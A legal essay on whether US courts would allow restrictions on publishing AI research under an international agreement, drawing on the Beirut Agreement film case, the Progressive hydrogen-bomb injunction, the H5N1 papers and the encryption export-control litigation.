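*Bullfrog Films v. Wick* concerned the Beirut Agreement, a treaty meant to help speech cross borders. The agreement grew out of an American proposal at a 1948 conference of UNESCO, the United Nations cultural organisation. Member countries exempt educational, scientific and cultural films from import duties and licences. A film-maker first gets a certificate from an agency in the film's home country, and the importing country then makes the final decision. According to the Los Angeles Times' *USIA Threatens to Back Out of Treaty in Row on Export of Films*, duties were so high that foreign distributors often refused films without a certificate.

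In the United States, the US Information Agency (USIA), which promoted the country's image abroad, issued the certificates. One of its regulations copied the treaty's definition, which requires materials to be "representative, authentic, and accurate". The agency wrote two more regulations to interpret that definition. One excluded films that "by special pleading attempt generally to influence opinion, conviction or policy", which the agency labelled propaganda. The other excluded films that might lend themselves to misrepresentation of the United States, or that seemed intended to attack political, economic or religious views.

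The agency's decisions under these rules were hard to defend. It refused a certificate to a film about uranium mining, in part because the film emphasised cancer among miners without mentioning that cigarettes might have caused it. It also refused one to a film about the environmental effects of American tactics in Vietnam, partly because "it attacks the United States". But it certified *Radiation ... Naturally*, a film by the Atomic Industrial Forum, a nuclear industry group. Independent film-makers and distributors sued in December 1985.

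In *Bullfrog Films, Inc. v. Wick* (1986), Judge A. Wallace Tashima ruled for the film-makers without a trial because the material facts were undisputed. The agency had said it was not restricting anyone, since the film-makers could still show their films anywhere if they paid the duties. Tashima held that once the government offers a benefit, it may not refuse it to people because of what they say. If refusing a tax break on these grounds violates the First Amendment, an outright ban on publication is a far more serious restriction.

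The agency also argued that courts should review limits on speech to foreign audiences more leniently because such speech is subordinate to important foreign policy considerations. Tashima found no "sliding scale" under which protection weakens the more closely a regulation relates to foreign affairs. He cited *Reid* for the principle that treaty obligations cannot justify otherwise unconstitutional conduct. The agency feared that other countries would accuse the United States of helping ineligible films avoid customs duties. Tashima pointed out that those countries could reject any film they did not consider educational.

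He went further than the film-makers had asked and also struck down the regulation that copied the treaty's words. Nobody had challenged the treaty itself, and he declined to rule on it. He reasoned that the Beirut Agreement was not self-executing, so its definition was only a broad guideline for each country to adapt. Its drafters "were not obligated to choose language with the United States Constitution in mind". He thought the agency could probably write rules that satisfied both the treaty and the Constitution.

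A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, affirmed the ruling in May 1988. The opinion by Poole (1988), in *Bullfrog Films v. Wick*, repeated the passage about the sliding scale. The panel rejected the film-makers' argument that the regulations violated the treaty, reasoning that the treaty's language permitted several readings and that UNESCO had referred to the regulations without criticism. But the Los Angeles Times' *Appeals Court Invalidates U.S. Rules Used to Block Educational Film Exports* reported that the panel found the regulations "neither justified by a compelling government purpose nor narrowly tailored". The panel also found them so vague that they gave officials "a virtual license to engage in censorship".

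### The threat to leave the treaty

The agency stopped approving educational films for more than a year after the 1986 ruling, while it appealed and drafted new rules. The new rules required a film that took a position to acknowledge that other positions existed, and let officials label certified films "propaganda". Tashima struck down these rules too, four days before the appeals court affirmed his first decision.

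The agency's director, Charles Wick, then told the court he would recommend leaving the Beirut Agreement if the latest ruling stood. A Justice Department official, James Spears, said the new rules followed the treaty as closely as possible, so any remaining problem "is not with the regulations, it's with the treaty". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Sets Deadline for Easing Film Export Rules*, Tashima wrote that the court "cannot suspend or stay the Constitution" because an official threatens to recommend withdrawal, and he gave the agency 60 days to revise the rules again.

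The appeals court put that ruling on hold in November 1988. In October 1991, Congress barred the agency from refusing a film because it advocates a viewpoint or because officials consider it propaganda, as the Ninth Circuit's *Bullfrog Films, Inc. v. Wick* (1992) recounts. The statute also barred officials from refusing a film as unrepresentative or inaccurate unless it contains "widespread and gross misstatements of fact". The treaty has no such qualification, so Congress in effect told the agency to apply the treaty's test loosely. The appeals court then dismissed most of the case as moot. The United States stayed in the agreement, and the State Department was still offering certificates in 2004, as its Bureau of Educational and Cultural Affairs' *The Beirut Agreement* explains.

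This was a fairly painless solution, and an AI agreement probably would not allow a similar one. A country that disliked an American film could still charge the duty, but it could not undo the publication of a model's weights. It would also be unlikely to accept an American statute that applied the agreement's central ban loosely.

### What carries over to AI

Both cases suggest that a treaty does not lower the standard a speech restriction must meet. The government has to show a serious harm, and a court will look for a way to prevent that harm or meet the treaty obligation while restricting less speech. *Boos* binds every American court on the points it decided. The appeals court's decision in *Bullfrog* binds only federal courts in the western states, including California, where the imagined laboratory is.

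The cases are weaker authority than they appear because the judges did not find in either one that the treaty required the restriction they struck down. In *Boos*, Congress thought a milder law would satisfy the treaty. In *Bullfrog*, the agency had added most of the offending language itself, and Tashima read the rest as a guideline. An agreement that expressly barred its parties from permitting the open release of certain model weights would present the conflict more directly than either case did.

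Both cases also involved a kind of speech that American courts protect most strongly. O'Connor stressed that the protesters wanted to engage in political speech on a public pavement, and Tashima stressed that the films expressed opinions on public controversies. A paper on how to train a large model more cheaply is neither political speech nor an opinion on a public controversy, although it may still have a good claim to protection as science.

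The most important difference is that neither the signs nor the films put anyone in physical danger. O'Connor noted that the government had not defended the ban on signs as a way to keep embassies secure. Tashima noted that the agency claimed no national security interest, and said that a "clear and direct threat to national security" would be the clearest example of an interest strong enough to leave speech unprotected. He had in mind *Haig v. Agee* (1981), in which the Supreme Court let the State Department revoke the passport of a former CIA agent who was exposing the agency's undercover officers, some of whom were later killed. Judges have often deferred to the executive on that sort of danger, so government lawyers defending an AI restriction would do better to present evidence of it first and cite the treaty afterwards.

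## The hydrogen bomb article and the publication of hazardous research

American courts have almost never forbidden a publication because of its scientific content. In 1979, one court barred a magazine for about six months from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. That case is the closest American precedent for an order forbidding a laboratory to publish a paper on AI. The judge had to apply two Supreme Court decisions, both of which had favoured the press.

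### Near and the Pentagon Papers

*Near v. Minnesota* (1931) concerned the *Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis newspaper that accused city officials of protecting gangsters. A state law let judges close down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and a judge used it to bar the publishers from producing such a paper again. The Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that the main purpose of press freedom was to prevent restraints before publication, and that officials who felt libelled could sue afterwards.

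Hughes allowed a few exceptions. He wrote that nobody would question a wartime government's power to stop the press from revealing when troopships would sail or where soldiers were stationed. The *Saturday Press* had no military information, so this remark was not part of the ruling, but later judges have looked to it for a national security exception.

In 1971 the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decision-making in Vietnam. The Supreme Court refused by six votes to three in *New York Times Co. v. United States*. In an unsigned, three-paragraph opinion, the Court held that any prior restraint faces a heavy presumption of invalidity, that the government carries a heavy burden of justifying one, and that the government had not met that burden. The Court did not explain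 what would have met it.

The best-known test comes from Justice Potter Stewart's concurrence, which only Justice White joined. Stewart voted for the newspapers because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Justice Brennan, writing alone, wanted proof that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea. Justices Black and Douglas would apparently never have allowed such an injunction. Justice Marshall reasoned that Congress had never authorised one.

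Lawyers often treat Stewart's words as the Court's own. Mark and Scher, for example, cite them to the unsigned opinion. The mistake matters because a future majority could adopt a looser or stricter test without overruling anything. A majority has already used a different test outside national security. In *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), the Court reviewed an order that stopped newspapers from reporting a murder suspect's confession. It asked whether the gravity of the harm, discounted by its improbability, justified the restraint, and whether the order would work, and it struck the order down. Government lawyers defending a ban on AI research would still much prefer this formula, because a small chance of an enormous catastrophe might satisfy it, while Stewart required near certainty.

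### Morland's article

Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former Air Force pilot, wanted to show that the hydrogen bomb's design was no longer much of a secret. He read encyclopedias and physics articles, toured weapons plants and interviewed people who knew the subject. From this he worked out the basic design, in which radiation from a small fission bomb compresses and ignites a separate supply of fusion fuel. He said he had used no classified documents.

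According to *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), an editor at *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, sent the article to the Department of Energy in February 1979 and asked officials to check its technical accuracy. The officials replied that a significant portion was secret and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine announced that it would publish unless a court stopped it, and the government sued on 8 March.

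The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which defines "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons as Restricted Data unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because an idea about bomb design is secret from the moment someone has it, even if that person is a private citizen working from library books. Under the ordinary classification system, by contrast, information is secret only if an official classifies it, and it must be something the government owns, produced or controls. The Act makes it a crime to disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe that it will injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign nation. It also lets the government ask a court for an injunction before the disclosure happens.

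Both sides filed sworn statements from scientists. The government's included one from Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the Second World War. Bethe stated that the article described the essential design of thermonuclear weapons, and that he did not believe scientists outside the government's weapons programmes knew that design. The magazine filed a statement from the physicist Theodore Postol, which drew on one of Bethe's published articles. The Secretaries of State and Defense warned that publication would help hydrogen bombs spread to more countries.

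Robert Warren, the trial judge, considered appointing his own panel of experts but decided that it would only produce more opinions. He admitted that "many wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals" could disagree completely about the case. He based his ruling on the written statements and the lawyers' arguments.

### Warren's reasoning

Warren found that the article could help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster by steering it away from dead ends, although he did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide. The country would still need a large industrial base and a group of talented scientists. As an example of a dead end, he cited a French team of the late 1930s that did not fully account for the fact that neutrons from one fission can cause more. No nuclear physicist noticed the oversight for about a year, although the idea looks elementary now.

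Warren accepted that parts of the article had appeared before, but he found that no public source correctly described the type of bomb design the United States used, and that choosing and combining the right pieces had taken real skill. A court that followed his reasoning could restrain an AI paper even if every technique in it had already been published, as long as nobody had combined them before.

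Warren gave three reasons why the Pentagon Papers case did not control: the Vietnam study was historical, whereas the article was technical; the government in 1971 had shown that publication would cause little more than embarrassment; and this time a statute authorised an injunction. The second reason understates the harm at issue in the earlier case. Justice White wrote that he was confident publication would do substantial damage, but he voted for the newspapers anyway. The third reason is much stronger, because White and Marshall had both put weight on the absence of a statute. An act of Congress that authorised injunctions might have changed White's vote.

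Warren's main argument compared the consequences of two possible mistakes. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but the error could be corrected later, whereas wrongly ruling against the government might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation". He called this the "disparity of risk". He also saw no plausible reason why readers needed the technical details to debate nuclear secrecy.

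Warren concluded that the article resembled a report of troop movements in wartime, and that the government had met Stewart's test, which he correctly attributed to two Justices. His conclusion about the test is hard to accept. He found "direct, immediate and irreparable damage" because publication would speed up other countries' bomb programmes, but such a programme takes years, and elsewhere in his findings he wrote only that the article "could" shorten the time. He actually weighed a terrible harm against its uncertain probability, which is much closer to the approach in *Nebraska Press* than to Stewart's test.

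That reasoning would appeal to anyone who thinks advanced AI could kill very large numbers of people, but it has no obvious limit. If the feared harm is large enough, almost any probability of it will outweigh a delay in publication, and judges are poorly placed to tell a one per cent risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

Before ruling, Warren offered the parties mediation, an idea he took from the Federation of American Scientists. In its brief, the Federation had warned that other fields, such as recombinant DNA, might one day produce knowledge that scientists should not publish. The mediation did not go ahead, and on 26 March Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publishing the restricted parts of the article.

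### The collapse of the case

In June Warren refused to lift the injunction, although a researcher had already found reports on hydrogen bomb design on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials had declassified them by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons, was annoyed by the case and wrote a long letter to a US senator that described much of the same design. He sent copies to newspapers, and the *Press Connection*, a small Madison daily, printed the letter on 16 September 1979.

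The government gave up the case the next day. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeals on 1 October in a one-word order, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). According to The Progressive's own account, Morland's article was its cover story that November. India claimed to have tested a thermonuclear device in 1998, and North Korea made the same claim in 2017, but no public evidence connects either programme to the article.

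Warren's ruling carries very little weight as precedent. A federal trial judge's decision does not bind other judges in the same district, or even the same judge in a later case, so Mark and Scher overstate the ruling's force when they say only that it is not binding outside its own court's jurisdiction. The ruling was also preliminary, so Warren decided only that the government was likely to win, and no appeals court reviewed it.

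A judge could still find the ruling persuasive because it is the only one that directly addresses born-secret information. A government lawyer would cite it to show that a court can block publication of a scientific article. The laboratory's lawyer could reply that the government had almost every advantage in 1979. The subject was the most destructive weapon ever built, Congress had passed a statute for exactly this purpose, and two cabinet secretaries had sworn to the danger. Even then, the judge had to stretch the word "immediate", and the injunction failed because one hobbyist knew enough about the weapon to describe it in a letter. AI research would be harder to contain because far more people work on it and many of them live in other countries.

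### The bird flu papers

The problem that the Federation of American Scientists had predicted arose in 2011. Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin each led a team that altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both teams. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

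In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board had no power to order this. No American law treats dangerous biology as born secret, so if the journals had refused, the government would have had to seek an injunction without a statute like the one Warren relied on. The journals held off on publishing, so the government never had to try. In January the researchers announced a pause in their experiments.

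The board reversed its advice at the end of March 2012, after seeing revised manuscripts and hearing more from the authors. It approved Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by twelve votes to six, partly because officials had found no workable way to give the full details only to the scientists who needed them. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The same experts had changed their advice on much the same experiments in about three months, which is a reason to doubt that a court could reliably judge such risks in a week.

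The Dutch government was stricter. It told Fouchier that sending his manuscript to an American journal was an export of sensitive technology, and that he needed a licence under European Union rules on goods with both civilian and military uses. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. His medical centre then challenged the requirement because it did not want the episode to set a precedent.

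A district court in Haarlem ruled for the government in September 2013. The European rules exempt basic scientific research, but the court held that the exemption did not cover Fouchier's work because it had a practical aim. In July 2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal set that judgment aside without deciding whether the law had required a licence. It reasoned that the centre no longer had a legal interest in the dispute because it had received the licence it applied for. Like the *Progressive* litigation, the case ended with the work published and no appeals court ruling on the underlying legal question.

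The American government could advise on publication of the paper and could have attached conditions to its grants, while the Dutch government could require a licence to publish the same paper. Under an international agreement on AI research, a European partner could probably use a similar licence rule fairly easily, but the United States would have to defend it as a prior restraint. American courts faced that problem in the dispute over licences for encryption code.

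### Classifying AI research

Mark and Scher consider a law that would treat AI research roughly as the Atomic Energy Act treats nuclear research. Government agencies would classify certain kinds of work, including that of private laboratories, and researchers could publish it only after declassification. They argue that using this law to stop a paper would be a "classic prior restraint", meaning a direct prohibition on publishing, and that the government would need hard evidence of direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In September 2025 they thought this evidence was missing, because nobody had demonstrated destruction by AI in the way the bomb's effects had been demonstrated before the nuclear cases. They also found no clear precedent for restraining speech because of a speculative risk, even an existential one.

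They are right about court orders and that Congress would have to act first. They argue that no agency now has authority to classify private AI research. The Defense Production Act, which some have suggested using, exists to secure supplies for national defence, not to restrict publication.

Their argument is less convincing as a description of classification in general. If Congress defined certain AI research as secret and only punished people after they published it, the law would be a content-based criminal statute, not a prior restraint. It would face strict scrutiny, but not the heavier presumption that defeated the government in the Pentagon Papers case. Mark and Scher partly recognise this when they note that a classification label restrains nobody until the government enforces it. Much would depend on the drafting, because a duty to submit every paper for clearance would be a prior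 restraint even if no official ever went to court.

People can also agree to secrecy. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), a former CIA officer had promised to let the agency review anything he wrote about it, then published a book without asking. The Supreme Court ordered him to hand over his profits, although the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information. The government could require a similar promise in its contracts with AI laboratories or as a condition of their staff's security clearances. Such promises would bind many of the people who do the most sensitive work, but not independent researchers who had signed nothing.

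Although the standard remains the view of only two Justices, a judge would probably require proof of *direct, immediate and irreparable* harm, because lower courts know the phrase and have nothing more authoritative to use.

### The encryption findings of 2026

The factual part of Mark and Scher's argument is now out of date. On 2 December 2026, the White House cyber office (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were "not publishing our methods". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption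 threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists the discovery was new and valid.

Anthropic had published other cryptographic research that same week, on the mathematics behind newer encryption standards. The company said this work had no practical consequences for today's systems. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), it showed the results to outside cryptographers and the government before releasing them. The company published a theoretical attack on newer standards but withheld a weakness in older systems that people still depend on.

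If a researcher at one of the companies wanted to publish the withheld method and the government sought an injunction, its case on directness would be stronger than its case against Morland. A reader of his article still had to build a bomb, while a reader of the method would need only computers, though perhaps a great many. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. The harm could also be irreparable. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, and no upgrade will protect messages they have already copied.

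The government would have difficulty showing that publication would cause immediate harm. The researcher's lawyer would begin with the government's own assessment that the advances pose no "immediate and widespread threat". Officials could answer that this assessment applied only while the method stayed secret. They might also ask for a temporary order, lasting until the most important systems have moved to safer encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, although other organisations will take longer. A judge would find an order with an end date easier to accept than permanent secrecy under a law like the Atomic Energy Act.

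The findings, which are mathematical results that AI systems helped to produce, would give less support to a ban on papers about AI itself. A paper on a cheaper way to train models would do harm only if someone used it to build a very capable model, had the model search for such a weakness, and then exploited what it found. Warren accepted about as many steps between publication and harm, but a judge applying Stewart's test properly should not. The findings are better evidence for restricting the release of the models, since anyone who obtained a sufficiently capable one could use it to look for the same weaknesses. Still, they are evidence only of a dangerous ability, because nobody has publicly shown that anyone used the weaknesses to break into anything.

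A trial over the method would also be more one-sided than the one before Warren. *The Progressive* found physicists who could contradict Bethe, but in 2026 the outside experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy, as the privacy and security researcher Soghoian (2026) understands it in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. They would risk losing access to further information if they spoke. Soghoian also gives a reason to doubt Warren's view that the public can manage without technical details. Because officials have not named the affected algorithms, people are guessing, and he fears this will push organisations into rushed upgrades that could take down important systems.

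### Whether the companies chose to withhold

On the public evidence, the withholding was legally voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI present it as their own decision, made after "close consultation" with the government about what to disclose and when. No public account mentions a court order, statute or classification decision that compelled them. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, cited a promise rather than a legal duty when he said that the companies had committed to act responsibly in a "White House Accord", according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

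It is harder to say how free the choice was. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported, without naming sources, that the administration had asked the laboratories to pause this line of work, and that it was unclear whether all of them did. The NSA disputed such reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs* (Barrett, 2026). However, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The disputed request concerned doing the research, not publishing it. VandeHei also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, so a laboratory might well hesitate to refuse a request.

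Informal pressure can violate the First Amendment. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not use threats of government action to suppress speech. However, a company that is content to stay quiet has no reason to sue. Such secrecy may last for years without a judge reviewing it, until a single laboratory or employee decides to publish.

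### Punishment after publication

The main alternative to blocking a paper's publication is to prosecute the person who published it. Justice White wrote in the Pentagon Papers case that he would have no difficulty upholding criminal convictions on facts that would not justify an injunction. A prosecution gives the defendant a jury and requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. It also comes after the public has seen the material, so people can judge whether the government exaggerated the danger.

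Congress has already written a law of this kind for weapons. Section 842(p) of the federal criminal code, enacted in 1999, prohibits teaching or distributing information about making or using explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction. It applies only if the speaker intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence, or gives it to a particular person knowing that this person intends to use it for one. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

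The law is defensible because it requires intent or knowledge, which distinguishes a chemistry teacher from an accomplice who explains the same reaction. A federal appeals court had relied on a similar distinction two years earlier in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, where the families of three murder victims sued the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book, and the court held that the First Amendment did not bar the lawsuit.

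Intent is also hard to prove. In 2003 Rod Coronado, an animal rights activist who had served time for arson, gave a talk in San Diego and explained how he had made his firebomb after an audience member asked. Prosecutors charged him under section 842(p), but the jury could not agree on a verdict. He later pleaded guilty and received a sentence of a year and a day.

As written, Section 842(p) would rarely apply to AI research. A paper on training methods is not information about making a weapon, and the law's definition of weapons of mass destruction covers chemical, biological and radiological weapons but not attacks on encryption. Congress could pass a similar law against, for example, publishing a method of breaking encryption with the intent that someone use it to commit a serious crime. Such a law would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, but it would not apply to a laboratory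 that publishes because it believes in open science, which is the kind of publisher an AI agreement would most need to stop.

A law that applied to that laboratory would have to require less than intent. The Atomic Energy Act requires only "reason to believe" that disclosure will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Almost any useful AI paper helps some foreign nation, so an AI statute with the same wording would cover much of the field, and a court would probably find it much too broad. A statute that applied only if the publisher knew that a particular result makes a specific, serious attack possible would be narrower, but no court has ruled on such a law for AI.

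Mark and Scher point out that prosecutors may have to reveal more secrets to prove that a disclosure was dangerous, so officials often deal with leaks through disciplinary action instead. Even a successful prosecution would not undo the publication, and the United States would still have failed to meet a treaty clause that required it to prevent publication. The prospect of prison would, however, deter researchers who are identifiable, employed and living in the United States.

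## Export controls on encryption code and technical data

Export controls are the existing American laws that officials would most likely use to carry out an AI agreement. They already require a licence to send certain unclassified technical information abroad. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons, and the Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mostly cover products with both civilian and military uses.

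Both sets of rules define an export very broadly. An engineer can export technical data by emailing a drawing to Paris or by explaining it to a French colleague in California. The Commerce rules call the conversation a "deemed export" because they treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country. Read literally, the rules cover a lot of ordinary scientific discussion, and government lawyers were among the first to doubt that the First Amendment allows this.

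### Edler Industries and the Justice Department's advice

In the 1970s Edler Industries, an American aerospace company, agreed to help a French firm with a manufacturing technique called tape wrapping. The company started work while its application for an export licence was pending and continued after the State Department refused it. Prosecutors won convictions against the company and Vernon Edler. According to Judge Ely's Ninth Circuit opinion, the company was fined $25,000 and Edler received a suspended two-year sentence with ten weekends in jail.

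In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), the Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial. It held that the First Amendment did not protect the assistance itself, but it read the export rules narrowly to avoid restricting protected speech. Under that reading, the rules covered only technical data "significantly and directly related" to specific items on the Munitions List, the government's list of controlled weapons. If the information also had peaceful uses, the exporter was liable only if it knew or had reason to know that the recipient intended the prohibited use. Nearly all AI research has peaceful uses, and a laboratory that posts a paper publicly has no particular recipient whose intentions it could know.

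In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, that the licensing of cryptographic information was a prior restraint and presumptively unconstitutional. The office thought the licensing scheme might be constitutional if it had more precise standards for refusing a licence and required the government to seek prompt court review of each refusal.

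The State Department proposed narrower rules in 1980 but did not add the court review. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981), Assistant Attorney General Theodore Olson distinguished three situations:

- An American company agrees to help a foreign enterprise acquire or use technology, as Edler did. The government may require a licence, because the advice is part of conduct it can control, much as the information one bank robber gives another is part of the robbery.
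- A company hands out technical data to promote a sale. A licence requirement would probably survive here too, because courts protect advertising less strongly than other speech.
- A person with no tie to any foreign enterprise shares data, with reason to know that someone might take it abroad and use it to make weapons. Olson's examples were a university lecturer and an engineer talking with foreign friends at home. He thought the government generally could not require a licence for this, absent something like a grave and immediate threat to national security.

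A laboratory that posts a paper on a public website looks most like the lecturer. The comparison is weaker for model weights, because Olson was writing about information that people learn from.

Olson admitted that the bank robbery comparison was imperfect, because the French firm was not breaking any American law. He answered that the United States has a compelling interest in keeping sensitive technology from developing abroad, and can protect that interest only by controlling the Americans who help. That reasoning would also justify controls on lecturers, so his distinction depends almost entirely on the agreement between the American and the foreign firm.

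Four weeks later Olson reviewed the Commerce Department's rules in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations* (1981). He did not believe that courts would require a professor to get a licence before telling foreign students something useful for overhauling computer chips. He thought licensing could apply only to exports "very likely to produce grave harm", such as giving an adversary data with direct military uses. But he thought the government could regulate many more exports if it replaced the licence requirement with penalties for exporters who knew or intended that the result would probably harm national security. Exporters who were unsure could ask Commerce for advice, but would not have to. Congress could use the same design for AI research, subject to the limits described earlier on laws that depend on intent.

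These memoranda are advice to agencies, and courts do not have to follow them. The State Department did not follow them very closely. In the 1990s, it told a doctoral student that he needed a licence to export an academic paper.

### The same code in a book and on a disk

In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether its export rules covered *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several encryption programs. Officials replied that the book was in the public domain and not covered. When Karn then asked about a disk that held only the source code from Part Five of the book, they classified the disk as a munition.

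The U.S. Department of State said that it was regulating "the conduct of exporting an article that functions to encrypt information", and that the regulation had nothing to do with the disk's expressive content. Anyone abroad could buy the book and type in the code, but using the disk was faster and avoided typing mistakes.

Karn sued and lost in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996). Judge Richey opened his opinion by calling the lawsuit a "classic example" of how people needlessly invoke the courts. He assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covered the code. He treated the rule as content-neutral because officials restricted the disk because of what it could do, and he upheld it under intermediate scrutiny. In his view, the President should decide whether encryption abroad would harm American intelligence-gathering. Richey counted the freedom to publish in print against Karn because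 it left him other ways to spread the same information, although the book might have seemed to be Karn's best evidence that the rule achieved little.

No appeals court reviewed this reasoning. In late 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's, and the appeals court sent the case back so that Karn could challenge the new rules.

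### Bernstein and the safeguards for licensing

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a paper, in source code that filled fewer than four printed pages, and in English instructions that translated the code almost word for word. In 1993 the State Department told him that he needed a licence to export any of the three. It dropped that requirement for the paper in June 1995, after he sued.

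Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly as a political argument. The rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which are common tools for checking that data has not changed. He wanted to show that this distinction was absurd because anyone could easily build an encryption system around a hash function. His code left the hash function out, so it could not encrypt anything on its own.

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she held that source code is speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, notes that she also described object code as a language that still contains the text of the source program. That December, Patel (1996) held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* that the arms export rules imposed an unlawful prior restraint on encryption speech. In 1997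 she struck down the new Commerce rules because they treated encryption software more strictly than other software.

In May 1999, a Ninth Circuit panel affirmed in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* by two votes to one. Fletcher (1999) wrote that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations. Bernstein supported this with statements from many experts, and the government filed nothing to rebut them. The government argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine directly. Judge Fletcher replied that a person must compile source code before a computer can run it. She added that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this surely would not allow the government to license speech.

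The panel then asked whether the licensing scheme had enough safeguards. The leading case was *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which a Baltimore cinema owner had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court held that a censor must decide within a short, fixed time, that a court must be able to review the decision quickly, and that the censor must be the one to go to court and prove its case.

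The encryption rules fell well short of this. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. An applicant could appeal within the Commerce Department, which promised an answer in a "reasonable time", but could not go to court. Fletcher concluded that the rules gave officials boundless discretion and lacked a firm deadline and judicial review. She did not need to decide whether the government also had to start the court case.

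The government never argued that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger national security, so the panel did not apply Justice Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case. The panel also did not consider how dangerous encryption was. A government that wanted to license AI publications could therefore try to satisfy the opinion by writing a definite standard, setting a deadline for decisions and letting a judge review refusals. A laboratory could use a computation threshold to determine whether it needed a licence, but officials would still need a clear rule for which models above the threshold to approve.

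A later case, *Thomas v. Chicago Park District*, discussed earlier, also weakened part of the reasoning. Fletcher thought the *Freedman* safeguards applied whether or not a licensing scheme was content-neutral, but *Thomas* relaxed them for content-neutral schemes. The encryption rules would fail even the looser version. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the current statute behind the Commerce rules, exempts export licensing from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies, so a licence requirement for AI papers under that statute could have much the same defect.

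Fletcher wrote in a footnote to *Bernstein* that the panel expressed no opinion on whether object code is protected, because Snuffle involved no object code and neither side had offered evidence about how cryptographers use it. Some accounts nonetheless treat the case as denying that protection. The panel affirmed an order that freed Bernstein from all the encryption rules, including those for object code, but only because it could not remove the unconstitutional part without rewriting the regulations line by line. Fletcher also stressed that much software is surely not expressive.

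Judge Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics use source code to discuss ideas, but he thought nearly everyone else exports it to make messages secret. He therefore concluded that Bernstein could not bring a facial challenge, which attacks the rules as a whole, and should have argued only that they were invalid as applied to his own work. Judge Bright joined Fletcher's opinion but acknowledged that Nelson's view had some merit. All three judges agreed that source code can be speech, but they disagreed about whether that was enough to support a facial challenge when most users only want to run the code.

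The opinion had legal force for less than five months. The Ninth Circuit withdrew it on 30 September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). It therefore binds no court, not even in California. The larger panel never ruled, because the government loosened the rules first. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes changes announced in September 1999 that allowed exports of encryption of any strength to most users after a technical review. From January 2000, people could also post encryption source code online without a licence if they notified the government.

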